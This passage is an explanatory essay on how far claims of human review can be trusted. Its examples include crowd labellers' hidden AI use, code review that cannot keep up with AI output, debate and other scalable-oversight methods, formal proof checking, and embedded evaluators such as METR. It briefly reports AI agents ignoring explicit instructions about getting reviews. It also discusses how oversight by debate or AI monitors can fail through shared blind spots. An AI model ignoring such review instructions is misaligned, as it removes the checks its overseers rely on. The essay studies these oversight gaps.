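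No students received unchecked materials or checked materials without the label. The results therefore can't show whether students benefited from the checking, the label, or having podcasts and quizzes at all. A fuller experiment would release the same drafts in four versions: checked and unchecked, each with and without the label. Some students would receive unchecked material with a false label. A university could hardly justify that before an exam but might allow it in a short exercise with a correction afterwards.

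Interviews and feedback from 36 students provide some evidence about the label. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the teaching assistant. Another took the material seriously after seeing the name of someone they had spoken to in tutorials. A name may therefore help most when readers already know the person, and a stranger's name on a consultancy report might help less.

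Some students relaxed once they saw the label, while one became more critical and asked deeper questions. Either response could be sensible if the check was sound. But the label could stay the same even if the checking got worse. The assistant spent about half an hour a week producing and checking the materials. If the university generated ten times as much material and allowed the same half hour, students would still see the same label.

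### Credits that readers like but don't believe

More information about how someone made a work doesn't necessarily make readers trust it. *Unspectacular Feed*, a November 2026 study, built a social media feed in which creators could disclose which AI techniques they had used, where in the image, and why. Fifteen viewers each rated nine posts about a conflict between the US and Iran. In 26 of the 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. In a later survey, viewers rated the credibility of a picture made without AI at 4.27 out of 5 on average, and that of an entirely AI-generated one at 1.53. The pictures differed in other ways too, so the gap isn't purely an effect of AI.

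It seems reasonable that an honest statement that a picture of a missile strike is AI-generated should make viewers trust the person who posted it more and the picture less. Disclosure histories seemed to help with trust in the poster, as 11 viewers agreed that profile information helped them assess a creator's reputation.

Detailed credits can look like evidence of care even when nobody has checked the details, and these credits were often unreliable. Fifteen other participants played creators and filled in the disclosures for three images each. One selected "audio cleanup" for all three, although none had any sound. For an image that came without a chat record, three people linked to chats from other tasks.

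*Unspectacular Feed* also cites an experiment in which news disclosures described human oversight and accountability as well as AI use. Readers checked sources more often, but they trusted the news less and were less willing to subscribe, even though they said they preferred detailed disclosures. A publisher that honestly describes both its AI use and its human review may therefore lose readers to one that mentions neither. In another cited experiment, labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, apparently because they took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true.

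### What bidders pay for human work

People may value human work even when they can't see any difference in it. McGurk and Khachaturov cite a study by Mandel and Imas that used incentive-compatible auctions. Bidders in these auctions do best by bidding what an item is worth to them, so their bids are better evidence of value than survey answers. People bid less for artwork they believed involved AI, and even slight involvement reduced its value disproportionately. McGurk and Khachaturov also cite a study that found people valued identical works more when labels named a human author.

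When the works are identical, the difference in value can only come from the label. Buyers may reasonably care who painted a work as well as how it looks, but they would pay the same premium for a false label as for a true one until they discovered the lie.

The auctions concern who made a work, so they don't show what people would pay for a human check. Buyers of a market report probably care less about its origin than art collectors do, and more about whether its figures are right. But if buyers of professional reports did react to AI in the same way, a small amount of AI drafting could remove much of the value of a firm's human work, and an excellent review might not restore it. The firm would then have a reason to hide the drafting. An auction of the same report with and without a named reviewer's statement could measure what buyers would pay for the check, or at least for their belief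 that it took place.

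## What the evidence implies for claims of scalable oversight

AI developers also make public claims of human review, such as that people rated the answers a model learned from, that engineers approve the code it writes, and that experts assessed its risks. Researchers who study scalable oversight also rely on human judges to test whether a method helps people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Outsiders see little of the checking behind any of these claims.

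| Claim | What an outsider can usually observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled the training data | A description in the model's documentation | Whether the labellers made the judgements themselves |
| Human judges did better with AI help | Accuracy scores, sometimes with transcripts | How much of the judgement was theirs |
| Engineers approve AI-written code | Company-wide percentages | Who read which changes, and how closely |
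| Experts assessed the model's risks | A public report with redactions, perhaps with an outside review | Much of the evidence |

### Labels from workers who may have used AI

A label is a judgement about one example, such as which of two answers is better. Developers train models to match these judgements and also use them to test whether a model or an oversight method works. Much of the labelling is paid by the task, so a worker who lets a chatbot decide earns more per hour.

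For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise extracts from medical papers. From keystroke records and a classifier for AI text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and language models are well suited to summarising, so the figure is not a good estimate for crowd work in general.

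A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), estimated LLM use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half. But workers who had been asked not to use AI left more of the essential keywords out of their summaries, so buyers who want human work may have to accept lower quality.

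Survey researchers have the same problem. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants on the Prolific panel admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended questions, and others may have done so without admitting it. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Passing an attention check is therefore poor evidence that a person read the questions, though the result doesn't show how many respondents use such agents.

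Most training labels are harder to check for AI use than summaries, because someone who clicks "answer B is better" leaves no text for a detector to examine. Buyers often judge quality by whether several labellers agree, but AI use can raise agreement while making the labels worse. Suppose three people label each example with one of two options, and each is independently right 80% of the time. All three agree on 52% of examples, and the majority is right on about 90%. Now suppose all three secretly use answers from the same model, which is right 85% of the time. They agree on every example, but the majority is right on only 85%.

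None of these studies looked at the doctors, lawyers and programmers whom AI companies hire for difficult labelling. Specialists have more to lose if a client catches them using a model, though they may also save more time by using one. They can also make mistakes when they do the work themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes an AI critic that found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Those people may have read the answers carefully and missed the errors, or hardly read them at all.

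A label can still reflect a person's judgement when the labeller used AI, as when someone looks up a drug interaction with a model and then decides which answer is safer. For some training purposes, the developer needs only an accurate label, whether it comes from a person or a model. But the source matters when the developer wants to know whether a model agrees with people, because high agreement with labels from a similar model may only show that the two models make the same mistakes.

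A developer could estimate how much AI use had damaged its labels by having some of the same workers relabel a random sample under supervision and without AI. Publishing how often the new labels differed from the originals would give outsiders better evidence than a statement that "human experts" labelled the data.

### What it means to steer or contribute

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The share of changes that a human reviewed could be higher or lower than that, so the figure doesn't measure oversight. An engineer can steer an AI agent by typing "make this page load faster", or contribute two lines to a change of five hundred, without reading the code the AI wrote. Engineers may also have read every line of the other 12% of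 changes after an AI wrote them without human input.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses human involvement as part of its case that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. Counting any step that still depends on a person makes sense for that purpose, but counting the changes that someone had examined would need a stricter definition of human involvement.

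Outsiders have trouble judging even the broader claim. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may be compatible with the October report, since AI could do much of the work on a change that an engineer still had to direct. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI likewise says humans are central to its AI development, while its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Those humans could be central because they choose the projects or fix what the agents can't, neither of which requires checking the finished work.

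Google has made a more direct claim of review elsewhere. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports the company's statement that human developers review this AI-generated code. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. If the statement is accurate, the AI-written share of the new code developers review has tripled since October 2024, but the percentage doesn't show whether they still read it as closely.

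A company rule that requires review is not enough to show that reviews happen, particularly when agents have to follow it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents tested on the same questions as researchers whose papers were not yet public ignored explicit instructions, including one on how often to get reviews from AI tools. A company would have to confirm from its records that each review happened.

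Companies could publish more useful figures without revealing any code. They could report how many changes were approved by someone other than the person who prompted the agent, how often reviewers rejected or substantially altered AI-written changes, and how many planted bugs reviewers caught. In open-source projects, anyone can at least see whether a reviewer left a comment, but companies keep even that private.

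### When output grows and reviewers' hours don't

Even a company that wants its engineers to read everything may run out of engineers. Let H be the hours available for review each week, N the number of changes, and t the hours that a proper review of one change takes. The largest share of changes that reviewers can examine properly is

H / (N × t),

up to a maximum of 100%. For illustration, suppose a team starts with 400 reviewer hours and 1,000 changes a week.

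| Situation | Changes per week | Time for a proper review | Reviewer hours | Share reviewed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 400 | 80% |
| Output grows eightfold | 8,000 | 30 minutes | 400 | 10% |
| Output grows eightfold and reviewer hours double | 8,000 | 30 minutes | 800 | 20% |
| Output grows eightfold and AI makes proper review four times faster | 8,000 | 7.5 minutes | 400 | 40% |

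If the original reviewers approve all 8,000 changes, they have three minutes for each, but the company could still truthfully say that a human approved every change.

Eightfold growth is a plausible assumption. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* reports that Anthropic's engineers had increased their quarterly output eightfold by May 2026, when AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. It also describes an AI-driven migration of a 50-million-line codebase in one day. A person reading 500 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to read that codebase.

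In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory around this shortage. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which can fall only as far as human time and experience allow. When automation costs fall faster than verification costs, more kinds of work become cheap to produce but too expensive to check. They expect firms to deploy much of this work anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the harm from hidden errors.

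Easy checking would explain why chatbots and image generators spread early, since users could judge a reply or a picture in seconds. But an agent that works for a week on an unfamiliar problem may produce a result that takes its user another week to assess.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People become expert partly by doing routine work, which firms automate first. Experts may then speed up their own replacement by turning what they know into training data. Open-source maintainers similarly worry about losing the beginners who would have succeeded them. The theory doesn't measure how fast these changes are happening. Verification also need not stay labor-intensive in every field, as computer-checked mathematics shows.

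Reviewers can use their limited time better by concentrating on the riskiest changes. A tenth of the code might account for most of the risk, for example because it controls access to a system. But if an AI selects the changes to review, it may share a blind spot with the AI that wrote them, as Catalini and colleagues warn.

Random sampling avoids relying on the AI to choose which changes humans review. If reviewers examine 800 of the 8,000 changes at random, would notice any serious flaw in them, and find none, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of all changes have such a flaw. That may be good enough for bugs that annoy users, but it still allows for around 30 seriously flawed changes a week. A clean sample gives little assurance if a single malicious change could disable a company's security. Even so, a company that reports checking a random tenth of its changes tells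 readers more than one that reports only that humans approve all its code.

### Debate and other help for human judges

Scalable oversight is an attempt to get more out of each hour of human judgement. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI gives an answer that depends on 1,000 steps of reasoning, and its opponent disputes the answer. The first AI states its result at the halfway point, the opponent picks which half to dispute, and they repeat this on that half. After about ten rounds they disagree about one step, and the judge only has to check that step.

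In debate, the judge checks only the step that the opponent disputes, which saves an enormous amount of work if the opponent finds the error. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls debate's reliance on one honest participant a strong assumption. If both AIs are copies of the same model and share a mistaken belief, neither will dispute the wrong step, so the judge won't look at it. Another known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning containing an error that the opponent can't locate. Researchers have proposed forms of debate that deal with this under further assumptions.

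Experiments suggest that debate can help people judge material they haven't seen. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The statement "a human judged the answer correct" could therefore be true even though that person had examined the arguments instead of the story.

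In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. But AI judges given human-like personas were more accurate still, at 78.5% compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A developer that cared only about accuracy might reasonably replace the human judges with AI ones, but it could then no longer describe the result as human oversight.

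The kind of help an AI gives also affects how much people think for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and that their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the findings of medical experiments on automation bias.

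In OpenAI's work on AI critics, teams of people and AI critics found about as many bugs as the AI critics alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. The people therefore seem to have been most useful for rejecting false complaints. A developer that claims "human oversight" of code could likewise report separate scores for the person, the AI and the two together. If the combined score is no better than the AI's, the developer shouldn't present the person as an extra safeguard against error.

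Chiesa and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need an honest opponent. Whenever a calculation depends on a human judgement, the person making the judgement digitally signs the question and their answer. In their example, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the employee's medical records. A physician answers the medical questions and signs each answer, and the AI can then prove to the employer that its conclusion follows from signed answers.

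The mathematics guarantees that nobody can forge or alter the physician's signed answers, but the employer still has to trust the physician to sign only genuine ones. A physician who let a chatbot answer would produce equally valid signatures. Chiesa and colleagues state this assumption. With their method, the employer has to trust a small number of signed human judgements instead of the AI's long calculation, and a regulator could at least investigate the named person who signed them.

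### Checking the work instead of the checker

The strongest alternative to all these signals is to check the work itself. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

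Nobody had to read the proof to verify it. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can run the checker again, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or a referee. A signed statement from a famous mathematician who had "reviewed the proof" would have added almost no assurance.

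People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of one half. In Lean, the statement takes only a few lines, plus the definitions they depend on. A mistake in those lines or definitions could have left Alpöge with a valid proof of a different statement.

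*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* collects examples of how a Lean translation can differ from the original mathematics. One Lean estimate involved m+5 derivatives where the original had m+4. Lean also gives some undefined expressions a default value, so an object can look well defined when it isn't. In one demonstration, someone changed "odd" to "prime" and the statement still compiled. An AI that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can easily drift from the author's meaning.

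The AI couldn't quietly swap the Riemann hypothesis for an easier problem, because Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 and thousands of mathematicians know what it means. For less famous results, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* recommends similar protection by having researchers freeze the list of claims before they run any checking tool. They should split an ambiguous claim into two, one for each reading. A human then reviews the readings and decides what to do about each mismatch. Researchers should also change one assumption at a time and rerun the check. If the proof still passes without an assumption that ought to matter, the proof probably never used that assumption.

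Results without a famous statement are harder to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in 372 families. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might have problems. Even for the 42%, a person would need to compare each formal statement with the text. This takes much less time than refereeing hundreds of proofs, but it still requires substantial time from people who know the subject. A second AI may not help with the comparison, because both systems could misread a sentence in the same way.

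Outside mathematics, the gap between what is checked and what is claimed is usually wider. A statistics program can confirm that a test gives a certain result for the data it received, but not that the researcher excluded the right patients. A simulation can solve its equations accurately with the wrong boundary conditions. Programmers can prove that software meets a formal specification, but the specification for a payment system may be long and contain errors. For the migrated codebase, engineers could run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This would be far better evidence than a few engineers' approval, at least for those inputs.

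The consultancy's forty-page report can be divided in the same way. Software can confirm that all eighty sources exist, and perhaps recalculate every total, so the purchasing manager no longer has to infer from the prose whether anyone checked the sources. Software can't settle whether the manager's company should enter the Brazilian market, because people haven't agreed on a standard that would make the advice right or wrong. The manager still needs someone's judgement for that.

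This approach therefore works mostly where people can specify, before seeing the work, what would make it correct. Many important claims about AI don't meet that condition. For example, the claim "This model will not deceive its users" has no accepted formal version, and a model that passes a thousand tests can still behave differently in a situation nobody tested. Readers of a safety report must therefore rely on people who have examined the evidence.

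### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders look at that evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to examine that material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

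This makes METR an attestor. Its word is more convincing than a company's statement about itself because METR did not build the models and its reputation depends on sound judgement. Anthropic also can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though it can require redactions.

Anthropic extensively redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain about it.

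Readers of a redacted report can't check the reasoning and have to trust the evaluator. METR's terms make that trust somewhat easier by letting it disclose that Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends heavily on hidden information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A company could still use redactions to hide embarrassing details, but it would have trouble hiding that something important was missing.

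There is also some evidence that METR does more than approve what it receives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement didn't change the reassuring overall conclusion, so it doesn't show what would happen if METR found a risk that should stop a release.

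In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

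The objection about authority seems the strongest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor after an unwelcome report, and the supervisor's agency can impose penalties. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass Anthropic, but it has no comparable power. This limits METR's ability to restrain Anthropic more than its value as a source of information. An evaluator without authority can still report truthfully, though fear of losing access might make it more cautious.

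Social ties are harder to assess than financial ones. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships don't show up in financial records. People who understand frontier AI well enough to evaluate it often know the people who build it, so a strict rule might exclude much of the available expertise. Evaluators from other countries or fields might be more detached, but they could also miss more. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A month after the announcement, Accenture itself faced accusations of publishing invented citations.

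Six people also can't review a company's entire output. Working 40 hours a week each, they would have 240 hours in total, well short of the 400 reviewer hours in the earlier illustration. They can examine how Anthropic reached a conclusion, sample its evidence and question its staff, but their approval of a risk report shouldn't count as a check of the code or labels behind it.

OpenAI announced a broader arrangement in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter a great deal if it lasted until after a model's release.

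Having four assessors could raise the chance that someone exposes a careless or false report (p in the condition for honest signing, pF ≥ r), but only if they examine the same things. If one organisation studies a model's internal workings and another tests it for deception, neither can easily tell whether the other did its job. A company could give two of them the same evidence and have them write their conclusions separately before discussing them. Readers could then see how often informed outsiders disagreed, even if they couldn't see the evidence.

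Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, Hugging Face's policy chief Irene Solaiman has argued, according to EconoTimes. Technical records can support some of their work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes protected hardware that signs a record of which AI model and scoring rules processed an application. The same technique could show that evaluators tested the model version a company claims to have tested, and that nobody altered the results afterwards. Like Content Credentials, such a record doesn't show that anyone's judgement was good.
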